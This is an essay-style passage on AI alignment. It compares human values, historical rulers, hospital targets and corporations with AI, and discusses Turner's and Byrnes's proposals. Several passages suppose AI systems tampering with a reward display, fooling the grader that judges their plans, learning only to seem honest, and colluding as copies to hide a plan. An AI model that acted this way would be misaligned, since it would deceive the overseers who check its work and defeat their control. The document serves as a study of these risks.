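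One reader objected that people have empathy because natural selection favoured it, and that nothing similar will happen to an AI. Turner replied that this explains where empathy came from but not how it works, a point he also makes about kin selection. He added that, by the same reasoning, aeroplanes couldn't fly because they didn't evolve as birds did.

That is a good answer to the claim that human-like caring is impossible in a machine, but a stronger objection is that learning from reward may produce caring only when the rewards include special social drives. Psychopathy suggests this, since psychopaths can learn from experience and still have little compassion. If so, an AI trained on some other reward won't come to care about people just because it learns roughly as people do, and someone will have to work out what the social drives are and build them in.

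A defender of Turner and Pope's view was encouraged by how much people differ in kindness. Picking the kindest person out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, because halving the group ten times leaves one person. If so little selection makes such a difference, perhaps engineers could push the same mechanism much further. But variation in a trait doesn't show that it can grow without limit, since the tallest person in a thousand is also much taller than average and nobody is four metres tall.

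Another reader imagined an AI chief executive whose reward is the company's share price. While the AI is weak, it can raise the price only by improving the company. When it becomes powerful, it takes control of the price display and sets it to any number. Turner denies that this is the natural result of training, because reward strengthens whatever the AI was already doing, and the AI need not come to want reward. An AI that has always been rewarded for improving products might like improving products.

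The cigarette example supports Turner to a point, since nobody develops a craving for a reward they have never had. But if the AI ever tampers with the display, even by accident, the reward will reinforce the tampering too. The AI will stay safe only if it never discovers that it can tamper with the display or has a reason not to.

### Too much learning from reward, or too little

Byrnes treats this as a design problem in two accounts of machines with brain-like learning. The danger comes from desires that fit the reward too closely, so the obvious remedy is to stop adjusting the desires at some point while letting the AI go on learning facts, though this has its own dangers.

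One problem is that the AI's final desires may depend on accidents, such as what it happened to experience before the adjustments stopped. Byrnes is more worried about situations that the AI's old concepts don't fit. Suppose designers give an AI a fixed desire for "human flourishing", and somebody then invents a technology that fits some parts of that idea but not others. A person would think about the technology from several angles and see how they felt about it. The AI has no human feelings to consult, so it might settle the question in a way that people would find bizarre.

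Byrnes suspects that people partly avoid both problems because their brains adjust social feelings only at certain times. On his hypothesis, you learn what other people's suffering looks like when they are in front of you, with faces and voices that your brain is built to recognise. When they are absent, the learning pauses but the feelings remain, so you don't learn to stop caring about your friends just because nothing bad happens to you when you wrong them behind their backs.

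Byrnes illustrates this with a supernatural being who offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant to him. By contrast, if an AI's reward depends only on what its trainers can observe, it learns that breaking rules is beneficial each time it gains something by breaking one without getting caught.

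A critic of this account replied that history is full of people who ignored suffering right in front of them, such as slave owners, who saw their slaves every day. The critic thinks much of modern compassion comes from culture and reasoning, which people absorb until their feelings change. Byrnes's hypothesis may explain how compassion survives when nobody is watching, but it doesn't by itself explain who receives it.

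### Sympathy and approval

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks what would happen if engineers gave an AI two of the drives he thinks people have. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that people you like or admire think well of you. Byrnes derives both drives from everyday behaviour and a proposed brain circuit, which he describes as a sketch, so they are still hypotheses.

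Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward would be dangerous on its own. A powerful AI that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or even replace humanity with whatever matter can feel the most pleasure. The first outcome would put people in something like Nozick's machine even if they had turned it down, because the AI would care about their pleasure and not about what they had chosen.

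It is also unclear whom the AI would sympathise with. People sympathise with their families and not with bacteria, but they disagree about flies. An AI might ignore humans, or it might care so much about the "welfare" of teddy bears that it gave them resources that humans needed.

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward stops most people from forcing happiness on their friends. Someone who enjoys being well thought of comes to take pride in being honest and helpful, and to respect other people's wishes and the norms of their group. If your friend wants to climb a cold mountain, you may think a warm bath would be more pleasant, but you would be ashamed to drug your friend and put them in one.

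Each drive could still go wrong the way dopamine does. An AI that wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it, which would satisfy the drive but defeat its purpose. Byrnes also leaves out two darker drives that he thinks people have, one to enjoy seeing enemies suffer and one to pick fights with them. An engineer can omit these, but nobody has tested how the remaining two would work without them, or without a human childhood.

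Byrnes finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and their combined effects harder still. He went back and forth for a long time on whether pride and shame would still restrain someone too powerful to be caught.

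## Rulers and planners who pursued targets with great power

Nobody has had as much power as the AI that Byrnes worries about, but some rulers have had so much that the people they harmed could do little to stop them. If people's own goals keep them from doing great harm, most of these rulers should have behaved tolerably well. But if people are kept in check by others who can stop them, the worst disasters should have happened where rulers had the most power and the fewest critics.

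### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn a farming country into an industrial power. One aim was to overtake Britain in steel production within fifteen years. Villagers built small blast furnaces in fields and backyards to help. In some places with a tradition of metalworking these furnaces made usable steel, but most could produce only worthless pig iron. Planners who counted only tonnes would have valued this iron as highly as steel.

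The grain targets did far more harm. By the late 1950s the government controlled how villagers grew, stored and ate their food. It had merged their farms into collectives, banned private trade and private stores of grain, and set up communal kitchens. After each autumn harvest it took some of the grain to feed the cities, exchange for industrial equipment and build up reserves. Local officials, whose careers depended on looking successful, greatly exaggerated their harvests. The government later blamed these officials for misleading it into taking too much.

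Few people dared to correct these mistakes. When Party leaders met at Lushan in the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised some of the campaign's policies. Mao's supporters treated this as an attack on Mao's leadership. The Party purged Peng, then purged or punished more than three million members. Officials who saw villagers starving that winter therefore had good reason to keep quiet.

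The 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller per person than the one before. Villages ran out of grain early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 million to 45 million deaths over three years, though a few estimates fall outside it. Researchers have to estimate how many more people died than usual, using records from a government that wanted to hide the famine.

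### Why people starved where the most grain grew

Meng and colleagues asked why so many people died when there seemed to be enough food. They estimated that the countryside kept about 2,329 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest after the government took its share, and that people needed about 804 to stay alive, averaged over all ages. The official figures may overstate the harvest. But to bring the average down to survival level, the government would have had to take 73% of the grain, several times the share it reported. So some villages must have had far less food than others.

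Meng and colleagues then compared 19 provinces, which had 77% of China's population and about 87% of the famine deaths. Death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, but only during the famine. False reports could create this pattern by making starving provinces look productive, so they estimated harvests from the weather, land quality and other facts that officials were not known to have falsified. The pattern remained. They also found, using the 1990 census, that counties well suited to growing grain had fewer survivors among people born around the time of the famine.

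They argue that the government fixed each region's contribution in advance, based on earlier harvests. It tried to leave farmers just enough to go on working, so productive regions gave up a larger share. When the harvest was poor, the contributions hardly changed. In the invented example below, the government sets contributions to leave an expected 200 kg per person, and every harvest is 15% smaller than expected.

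| Grain per person per year | Poorer province | Productive province | Productive province whose officials exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest the government expects | 240 kg | 400 kg | 480 kg |
| Grain it takes | 40 kg | 200 kg | 280 kg |
| Actual harvest | 204 kg | 340 kg | 340 kg |
| Grain left to eat | 164 kg | 140 kg | 60 kg |

The productive province ends up with less food than the poorer one, although it grew much more. It still has enough to survive, which takes about 82 kg of grain per person a year, or 804 calories a day. But if officials exaggerate the expected harvest by a fifth, people starve. If the government had waited to see the real harvest, it could have left everyone 200 kg and still taken 140 kg per person from the productive province.

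Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that this inflexible system caused 32–43% of the deaths. They also cite another study's estimate that about 16% were due to political radicalism, which led some regions to hand over even more grain.

### Bad targets, false reports, indifference and cruelty

Several things went wrong at once, and they don't all support the same theory. The steel campaign had a bad target because it rewarded unusable metal. The false harvest reports illustrate the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, since officials manipulated the measure to protect themselves.

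Neither problem fully explains why the government took so long to act. It didn't respond systematically until the summer of 1960, by which time a large proportion of the victims had died. It cut rations in the cities, but usually kept them high enough to live on. This looks like indifference to villagers, and the leaders seem to have cared less about villagers' lives than about industry and the cities. Some policies were also cruel. Officials ran vicious campaigns against people who hid grain, and the government stopped hungry peasants from leaving their villages.

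Honest reports would have helped if the leaders wanted to feed the villagers but believed they had plenty of food, though not if the leaders didn't care. In 1961 production per person was about the same as in 1960, yet the death rate fell. The government had at last sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up thirty million tonnes of reserves, and had begun to import more grain than it exported. It could have saved many people by doing this earlier. The leaders may not have known how bad things were, but they had punished the people most likely to tell them.

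The Great Leap Forward is a poor example of strong optimisation. Mao had enormous power, but his government chose its policies badly and was slow to notice that they were failing. The campaign didn't even meet its own goals, because grain production fell and much of the iron was useless. Catastrophic exploitation means scoring well on the goal pursued, and only the officials who sent in glowing reports did that. A cleverer ruler with the same goals might have prevented many of the deaths by adjusting how much grain people had to contribute. But the famine does show that people with imperfect goals can cause disasters, since a ruler with enough power can kill millions even when he is bad at finding policies that achieve his goals.

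Whether the rulers meant well is harder to settle. In an online discussion, one participant argued that making a friend ten times as intelligent would probably be bad for the world, because greater ability magnifies a person's mistakes. As examples, the participant listed well-meant policies of dictators that did harm, including Stalin's collectivisation of farms. The other participant had expected to object that such dictators either didn't mean well or had to spend most of their power on staying in office. The purge of Peng fits this objection. If Mao cared more about keeping his position than about feeding villagers, we can learn little from the famine about what a kind but mistaken ruler would do.

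### Waiting times in English hospitals

Governments can also pursue crude targets without causing a disaster. From 2001 the British government rated every English health service organisation each year, giving three stars to the best and none to the worst. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, especially for waiting times. The government published the ratings, and managers whose organisations did badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror" and compare it to a diluted form of Soviet planning.

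Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Some ambulance services had been reaching only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and three years later even the worst reached nearly 70%. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which didn't use the ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients were waiting that long.

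But some of these results were false or were achieved in ways that harmed other patients. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had altered recorded response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

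Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically checked the data. Officially, 96% of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had.

Later research suggests that much of the improvement was real. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) found in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* that the targets reduced long waits in England relative to Scotland, in both published and unpublished data. Two years later, in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, they found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or sent patients home in worse health.

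The NHS four-hour waiting target even seems to have saved lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that it cut affected patients' time in emergency departments by 21 minutes. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (Institute for Fiscal Studies) reports that these patients' risk of dying within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The target also led doctors to admit more patients, but Gruber and colleagues think the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved the lives.

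Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study of planned hospital care between 2006 and 2009. Official waiting times fell sharply, but patients' total waiting time didn't, because some spent longer in assessment before they joined the official list.

The damage stayed limited partly because the targets were fairly good. Most patients want to be seen quickly, so a hospital that aimed for shorter waits was usually helping them. Patients, auditors and politicians could also object. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that many doctors' surgeries wouldn't book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. They had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and a later appointment would have counted as a failure. Auditors found that nine hospital trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists. Four of the trusts had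 identified the problem themselves, but the other five cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

We can't tell how much each of these reasons mattered. Chinese villagers had both a worse target and less chance to object, so the comparison doesn't show whether the English targets would have stayed harmless if nobody had been able to complain.

### Students with power over other people's money

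Experiments can vary power while keeping other things roughly the same. For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader anonymously decided how much money they and their followers, either one or three people, would get. The followers were in the same room but had no say.

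A leader with one follower could leave the payments unchanged, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders could also gain 150 points and make the follower lose 180. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose one of the two selfish options.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
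| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders with more power were more selfish, but power may not be the whole reason. With three followers, the leader's gain and the total loss stayed the same, so each follower lost 20 points instead of 60. Some leaders may have felt less guilty about taking a little from several people than a lot from one. The fourth option also offered three times the gain, so it was more tempting. But real power often lets people spread the losses and gain more, as when a minister diverts public money, which takes very little from each taxpayer and may earn the minister a fortune.

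The second experiment included 240 students, 168 of whom were leaders. The researchers first asked the students what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. They told everyone the result, then gave some of the leaders more power in two steps. Leaders were most selfish when they had both more power and high testosterone. Leaders who scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effects of power.

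We can learn very little about rulers from these experiments. The first took about 15 minutes, and the leaders earned between $12 and $21. A ruler has years in which to form habits, advisers who may flatter or restrain them, and perhaps a fear of being killed by rivals. Rulers also care about their reputations, whereas the leaders in the experiment were anonymous. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that ordinary people misbehave only when they are desperate or have cruel beliefs. But about a fifth of the most powerful leaders in the first experiment refused to enrich themselves at their followers' expense, which is consistent with Mead's (2018) observation, in a study of power and narcissism, that not everyone misuses power.

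### Who becomes powerful

The experiments have a clear advantage over history because the researchers chose the leaders at random. Bendahan and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from real leaders whether power corrupted them or they were already corrupt when they sought it.

Selection alone can make rulers much more ruthless than people in general. Suppose 5% of people are ruthless, and a ruthless person is ten times as likely as anyone else to win power. About 34% of rulers will then be ruthless, even if power never changes anybody. The record of past rulers would therefore make the average person look far more dangerous than they are. This selection doesn't apply to Turner's imagined brother, who became a dictator without having to defeat any rivals.

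Selection can also favour decent people. Voters may reject candidates who seem cruel, and a party may promote people who have handled smaller responsibilities well. A decent elected leader is therefore weak evidence that most people would be decent in office. Selection would still matter if the powerful agent were an AI. If companies gave the most responsibility to whichever systems produced the best results, they might favour systems that cheat without getting caught.

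### Courts, neighbours and the ability to object

Many people think good conduct depends on others being able to respond to bad conduct. A dishonest builder loses customers, and a violent neighbour may go to prison. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, applies this idea to AI. According to the talk, societies use formal and informal institutions to decide which behaviour is acceptable and then bring people's behaviour into line, rather than giving everyone the same innate preferences.

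A critic in another online discussion similarly argued that a society where terrible behaviour was common wouldn't last, so it isn't surprising that most people behave acceptably by local standards. To learn what people really want, we should look at what they do when nobody can punish them. There are few records of this, partly because keeping them makes punishment more likely. People who arrange to act without consequences are also unusual, so they may behave worse than average.

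The critic's opponent thought that the brain's reward system gives people empathy for their own group by adulthood, without much help from society. The critic replied that we infer what the reward system was meant to produce from how people turn out, so it is bound to seem successful. This is a fair warning against circular reasoning, but it doesn't show that people lack empathy or would lose it without police.

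Institutions can also lead people to behave badly. In China, officials faced pressure to exaggerate harvests, and those who criticised the campaign risked punishment. Bevan and Hood worry about a milder version in English hospitals, where honest managers might start to manipulate their figures after seeing that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Meng and colleagues note that over 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century happened in economies without markets, including the Soviet Union and North Korea. Their governments controlled the food supply and allowed little criticism. So the explanation is most convincing when limited to institutions that the people affected can influence.

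If this is what keeps people safe, AI systems may need something similar. The 2025 talk suggests training them to understand a community's norms and to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in debate. It also proposes having juries of people judge what AI models do. Voudouris and colleagues explain that this kind of oversight will be difficult because human supervisors have limited attention, disagree about values and often can't check expert work. A jury can restrain an AI only if the jury can understand what the AI did and somebody can enforce the verdict.

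### Why companies haven't taken over the world

Grace uses corporations to question whether powerful agents with imperfect goals threaten human survival. A large company can do many things that no individual can, and its goals often differ from what the public wants. People sometimes suffer as a result, but companies have not destroyed humanity, and most people would rather live with them than without them.

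The two researchers who replied to Grace argued that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else. A company is a fairly small group of people who only partly share its goals and find it hard to coordinate. An AI's abilities might keep growing long after a company's had stopped.

If a company's secret plan needs 300 employees, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 5%. If 300 copies of the same AI carry out the plan, they may all make the same decision, so the chance that nobody exposes it could be close to 99%. Companies may therefore be safe partly because their employees have lives and consciences of their own.

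One reader suspected that this reply would still support false conclusions. Soldiers have become much more powerful over the centuries, and the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with only 168 of them. By the same reasoning, one soldier should eventually be able to conquer the world. That hasn't happened because other people have better weapons too, and a soldier who wants to seize power needs help from people who may refuse. AI systems might similarly keep one another in check, and people might get better at controlling them.

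This depends on whether AI systems would work together against people, and on how quickly they improve. One of the researchers who replied to Grace said that if AI improved very fast, there would be little reason to expect it to stay within human institutions. The researcher also worried about a slower danger, that AI systems might obey the law while people, who still legally owned everything, found it harder and harder to get what they wanted.

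The reader answered that people already deal with companies and governments that are cleverer than they are and sometimes trick them, yet people are better off than they were in the Stone Age. The researcher replied that optimising imperfect goals might help up to a point and then start to do harm, as in the example of the website that recommends content. We can't infer where that point is from the success of companies so far.

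### Pride without an audience

Some people behave well even when nobody could punish them. In 2000 a London hospital trust, St George's, twice drew attention to its own failures after runs of bad results in heart and lung transplants. It stopped doing the operations before the government withdrew its permission. The staff didn't wait to be caught, but they may have expected someone to find out eventually, so this doesn't prove they would have done the same in complete secrecy.

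In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist arguing about whether such behaviour could survive a huge imbalance of power. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI could find lies that nobody would discover, so the same thought wouldn't restrain it. On this view, Approval Reward makes people cooperate only because they have roughly equal power and can shame one another.

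The optimist replies that people can also care about how they would look to someone who isn't watching. A person may want to live up to the standards of Jesus or even a cartoon character. They can't brainwash a cartoon character into admiring them, so the easiest way to feel proud is to act in ways they think it would admire.

The pessimist doubts that this would last without some contact with real people, because people who spend too long alone or have unchecked power over others often lose their way. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, remained fairly sane and humble.

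Lee is a useful example against the claim that great power always ruins people, but his power was not absolute, as the optimist admits, so he doesn't show what an all-powerful ruler would do. He had to win elections and govern a small country that depended on foreign trade. His government also imprisoned political opponents without trial, and they might have disagreed that he was restrained. We also can't infer from one good ruler how common good rulers are.

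A better argument for the optimist is that fear of getting caught doesn't explain Byrnes's honesty very well. He worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he will happily disagree with people in public when he is confident that he is right, knowing that they will think less of him. He seems to care about being honest and correct, whether or not this makes him popular. An AI that only feared getting caught would be far more dangerous, because it would wait until it had a plan that couldn't fail.

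Byrnes's pessimist also worries that an AI could change the standards it is proud of meeting. It might obey every social norm while gradually shifting those norms towards whatever it wanted. Human culture already drifts in ways nobody planned. The optimist thinks a far-sighted AI that cared about being good would notice what it was doing and stop. This is possible, but rulers who control the schools and newspapers may sincerely believe that the public has come to share their opinions.

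Byrnes concludes that some motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they developed in the right way. He is most hopeful about pride that grows out of something a person already enjoys, such as working out what is true. Someone who learns honesty mainly from other people's approval may learn only how to seem honest.

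## A child who values hard work and a child who values being judged hard-working

An AI that has learned only how to seem honest may behave just like an honest one for as long as people can check its work. Turner thinks designers can avoid building such an AI if they copy the way people come to care about things. He set out the idea in three essays in late 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. These essays are the main attempt to draw advice from the human example about how to design an AI's objectives.

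### The two children

Turner imagines a mother whose son misbehaves at school and does no work. She can make him care either about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would *judge* to be working hard and behaving well.

At first the results look the same. The second boy chooses the plan he expects his mother to rate most highly, and while he is young that plan involves doing his homework. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve spending time near him. So the boy works a little less and hangs around the gym a little more. Later he studies how she judges plans and discovers that if he writes certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a certain angle, his model of her gives a rating of 10 million, whereas hard work gets 8 or 9. The boy who values hard work never looks for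 such tricks, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work.

The second boy wants exactly what his mother made him want. To keep him working, she would have to judge every plan he could think of and never rate a trick above the best honest plan. Even if he could do only ten things at each of twenty steps, he would have 100 billion billion plans.

The mother's judgement is what Turner calls a grader, a procedure that scores the plans of an agent searching for high scores. In the AI version, designers who want diamonds train one part of an AI to propose plans and another to predict how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the training works, the first part pursues high predictions rather than diamonds. Turner thinks the complexity of human values has little to do with this problem, because a clever enough agent could also fool a grader for simple goals such as petting dogs or planting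 flowers. In the second essay, *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, he is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an agent as clever as the ones it would have to judge, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat cleverer than the agent.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, makes a similar point about AI systems that help to train or check other AI systems. The main system is more likely to exploit its helper if it is trying to raise the helper's output than if its goal is largely independent of that output.

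### Using a rating and living for it

People rate plans all the time, but Turner doesn't think this makes them resemble the second child. If you think of five ways to spend the day with your brother and choose the one that sounds most fun, you are using a rating to help you have fun. You would be like the second child if your only aim were to find the plan that *sounds* most fun, whether or not you enjoyed it.

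He illustrates the difference with two versions of a man called Bill. One finds his diamonds missing and quickly decides whether to call the police. The other lies on his bed wanting only to believe that he has diamonds, and studies neuroscience to delude himself better. Both have to judge which plans are promising, but only the second has a favourable judgement as his goal.

The criticism doesn't apply to every use of grading. Designers may still reward an AI during training each time it touches a diamond, because the trained AI won't necessarily want the reward. The criticism holds even if the AI tampers with nothing. An AI that wants plans that Albert Einstein would have approved of can look for arguments that would have fooled him, even though he is dead.

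One reader pointed out that some graders are impossible to fool. For example, a grader could give a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed, but his claim is narrower. He says nobody knows how to safely grade plans for tasks they couldn't have spelled out themselves. People would usually want a very capable AI for tasks of this kind.

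### Someone who likes candy

If a value isn't a score to maximise, Turner needs to explain what it is. He thinks a value is a large collection of influences on a person's decisions, each triggered by certain circumstances and built up by rewards over a lifetime. Someone who values candy might have thousands of them, such as:

- if you see candy, reach for it;
- if you are hungry and low on sugar, and the plan you are considering could get you candy, make that a goal;
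- if you hear the word "candy" when you are hungry, salivate.

Without the third influence, the person's mouth stays dry, but they still go to the candy shop. Little changes if the second influence needs slightly more hunger to take effect. But if we replaced the idea of candy with the idea of flowers in every influence, the person would start eating flowers. So a value can survive a lot of damage as long as its central idea stays roughly intact.

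Even a terrible influence may do no harm if nothing triggers it. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he will stay away and try to change. His good conduct depends on that knowledge, since a man who had never visited the house wouldn't know to avoid it.

On this account, it makes no sense to maximise a love of candy, because the brain may contain no single quantity to maximise. If someone searched for the thought that set off these influences most strongly, they would probably find something bizarre that tricked them rather than a life full of candy. Turner says that values steer a person's search for plans and are not what the search maximises. He calls an agent with such values a values-executing agent.

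He also compares two fanatics, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. Their goals differ, but he expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, whereas an AI that wanted high *estimates* of its diamond production would not. If he is right, the kind of difference between two goals matters as well as its size.

### How the first child avoids fooling himself

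In Turner's account, the first boy's friends are talking about the video game Fortnite at school one morning. He predicts that if he keeps listening, he will daydream about the game in maths class. This conflicts with his new wish to work hard, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He has noticed a threat to something he cares about and avoided it, without searching for the plan that he would rate most highly.

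The same ability could protect a machine from worse dangers. Suppose an AI that values diamonds can either research better ways of making them or imagine, in detail, a hostile superintelligence that would persuade it to adopt a useless plan. If the AI can predict that imagining the superintelligence would lead to few diamonds, it won't start. Turner argues that almost any reflective agent, one that can think about its own thinking, has a reason to avoid thoughts likely to deceive it, whatever it values. However, the child who values being judged hard-working has a reason to seek out such thoughts.

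The child who values hard work can still make serious mistakes. A reader called tailcalled imagined the boy reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and dying after asking a friend to operate. Turner accepted that this could happen. He claimed only that the boy isn't looking for such errors, so they should be much rarer than in an agent that is looking for them.

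A desire can also lead a person to believe, wrongly, that satisfying it serves their other values. Someone who wants a golden laptop may persuade themselves that buying it will stimulate the economy and so help people. Turner expects this to stop once an agent is clever enough to find a compromise among its values. That is a guess, and clever people are often very good at finding excuses for what they already want to do.

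### A planner that starts from doing nothing

Turner also sketched a program for a values-executing agent that wants diamonds. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and predicts what will happen. It then thinks of five possible changes to the plan and adopts those it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't think of an improvement, then acts. The resulting plan may include a different kind of search, such as a search for ways to improve the agent's methods of making diamonds.

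The agent never lists every possible plan, and it may stop early. Suppose one in ten of the changes it could consider would help. A batch of five will contain no improvement 59% of the time, so the agent will often settle for a modest plan, whereas a batch of fifty will contain none only about 0.5% of the time. An agent that considers larger batches will find better plans, but it will also encounter more changes that only look like improvements.

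The program surprised the alignment researcher Rohin Shah because it looked to him like what Turner was warning against. One part suggests plans, another scores them, and the program keeps raising the score. Shah asked what would have to change to make it a bad design.

Turner answered that the bad version would care about its own scoring procedure giving high scores, and would also think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman score the same plans differently, but they also think of different plans because they have spent years practising different things. Similarly, an agent that training had rewarded for getting high scores would have learned tricks for raising scores and would naturally think of studying the scorer, whereas an agent rewarded for making diamonds would mostly think about diamonds.

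Shah largely accepted this but replied that the agent's safety then depends on its history of rewards, which the essays barely cover. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line between the two kinds of agent. Shah couldn't find a definition that put Turner's program on one side and an AI seeking human approval on the other. This is a real weakness in the proposal, because designers can't follow advice to stay on one side of a line if nobody knows where it is.

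### A mother who is harder to fool

Byrnes suspected that Turner was really objecting to crude graders. A mother is easy to fool if she looks only at the predicted results of a plan, never learns anything new and has to judge every wild idea her son can invent. She would do much better if her judgement developed along with his, if he brought her mostly ordinary plans, and if she rejected anything suspicious, such as strange symbols on a blackboard. Byrnes added that a grader can withstand damage as well as a love of candy can. A grader that compares each plan with a billion stored patterns will hardly be affected by losing a few.

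After the two talked, Turner blamed the disagreement on his own unclear writing and added a note explaining that he objects only to agents whose main or only aim is a high grade. Byrnes later made the distinction more clearly. He thinks everybody has something like a grader, which is roughly the feeling that a plan is a good idea, and that it is hard to imagine a person acting without one, but that only a hedonist makes that feeling the goal. Turner replied that he couldn't find where they disagreed.

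Another of Byrnes's objections still applies despite this agreement. Suppose a programmer builds an AI that values diamonds, but the AI's idea of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The AI may then find a new way of making diamonds that it considers brilliant and the programmer considers a loophole. The programmer, like the mother, ends up with a clever agent that has exploited a mistake. This can happen even though the design looks free of conflict, with no part of the AI trying to fool another.

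### Searching more widely

In the discussion of *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI and philosophy, started from his own experience. Considering more plans makes him more likely to find an unusually good one, but also more likely to fall for a terrible one. He knows this can happen because he has regretted things he once rated highly and has seen people taken in by propaganda. He can search more selectively, or improve his judgement so that he can search more widely at the same risk. If he does both for long enough, he will be comparing a huge number of plans. Dai asked whether it would still make sense to say that he wasn't optimising a grader.

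Turner thinks it would, because the search would still serve a purpose beyond the rating. His test is whether someone wants to be handed the plan they would rate most highly. Someone like Dai would not strongly want this. He might be curious about the plan, but he wouldn't want to carry it out, because he would suspect a trick. The second child would want that plan more than anything else.

This is a good way to tell the two motives apart, but it doesn't remove Dai's risk. The optimiser's curse, by which the best-looking of many options tends to disappoint, affects honest searchers too. Turner accepts that it can't be avoided completely, but he expects the errors to stay small for people and for machines that think as people do. He says he might choose badly between three research projects because he was grumpy, but wouldn't expect the mistake to kill him. That is reasonable for a choice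 between three projects, but much less so for an agent comparing millions of untried plans.

Another reader, Vivek Hebbar, suggested how people could come to distrust their own judgement. Perhaps they are loyal to some ideal set of values, and their everyday judgement is an attempt to approximate it. If they use that judgement to rate the plan "consider everything and do whatever I rate highest", they can foresee trouble and give it a low rating. Dai found this tempting but said he doesn't know what his ideal values are, so he can't tell what he would be approximating. A simpler suggestion in the same discussion was to compare foresight with hindsight, as when you expect to like coffee and then find it disgusting. That comparison isn't possible after a mistake that leaves nobody able to look back on it.

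Turner also imagined Nate Soares objecting that becoming cleverer amounts to considering more options, so the danger would return as the AI improved itself. Turner replied that an AI that cared about diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that led it to deceive itself. But the AI would have to foresee this before making the change, so this reply relies on the same kind of promise Turner made about his concern for his brother.

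### A child with almost the right value

The most serious objection is Shah's main one, that any AI worth building will produce plans very strongly selected for something, however its mind works. An AI that wants high grades may trick the grader, and an AI with values of its own may have values slightly different from what people wanted. Shah complained that the essays examine the first danger closely and mostly ignore the second. He asked why the mother wouldn't end up with a boy who values *challenging* work, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

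Shah also doubts that considering only two or three plans makes an agent safe, since something must have picked those few out of all the possible ones. The plans might be safe if they closely resembled ones that people had tried before, but eventually people will want an AI to do something new.

Turner replied that Shah was requiring only one of the two designs to be perfect. He argued that a grader fails if it badly overrates even one of a vast number of plans, whereas values don't have to be exactly right. In one example that both men accepted, an AI with Shah's present values would probably do about as well as one with the values Shah would reach after ideal reflection.

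But the most worrying mistakes are wrong pieces that somebody adds by accident, rather than missing pieces like the lost urge to salivate. In Shah's examples, a trainer might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for making it, or might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". That thought leads to diamonds at first, but later leads the AI to fill the universe with clear quartz.

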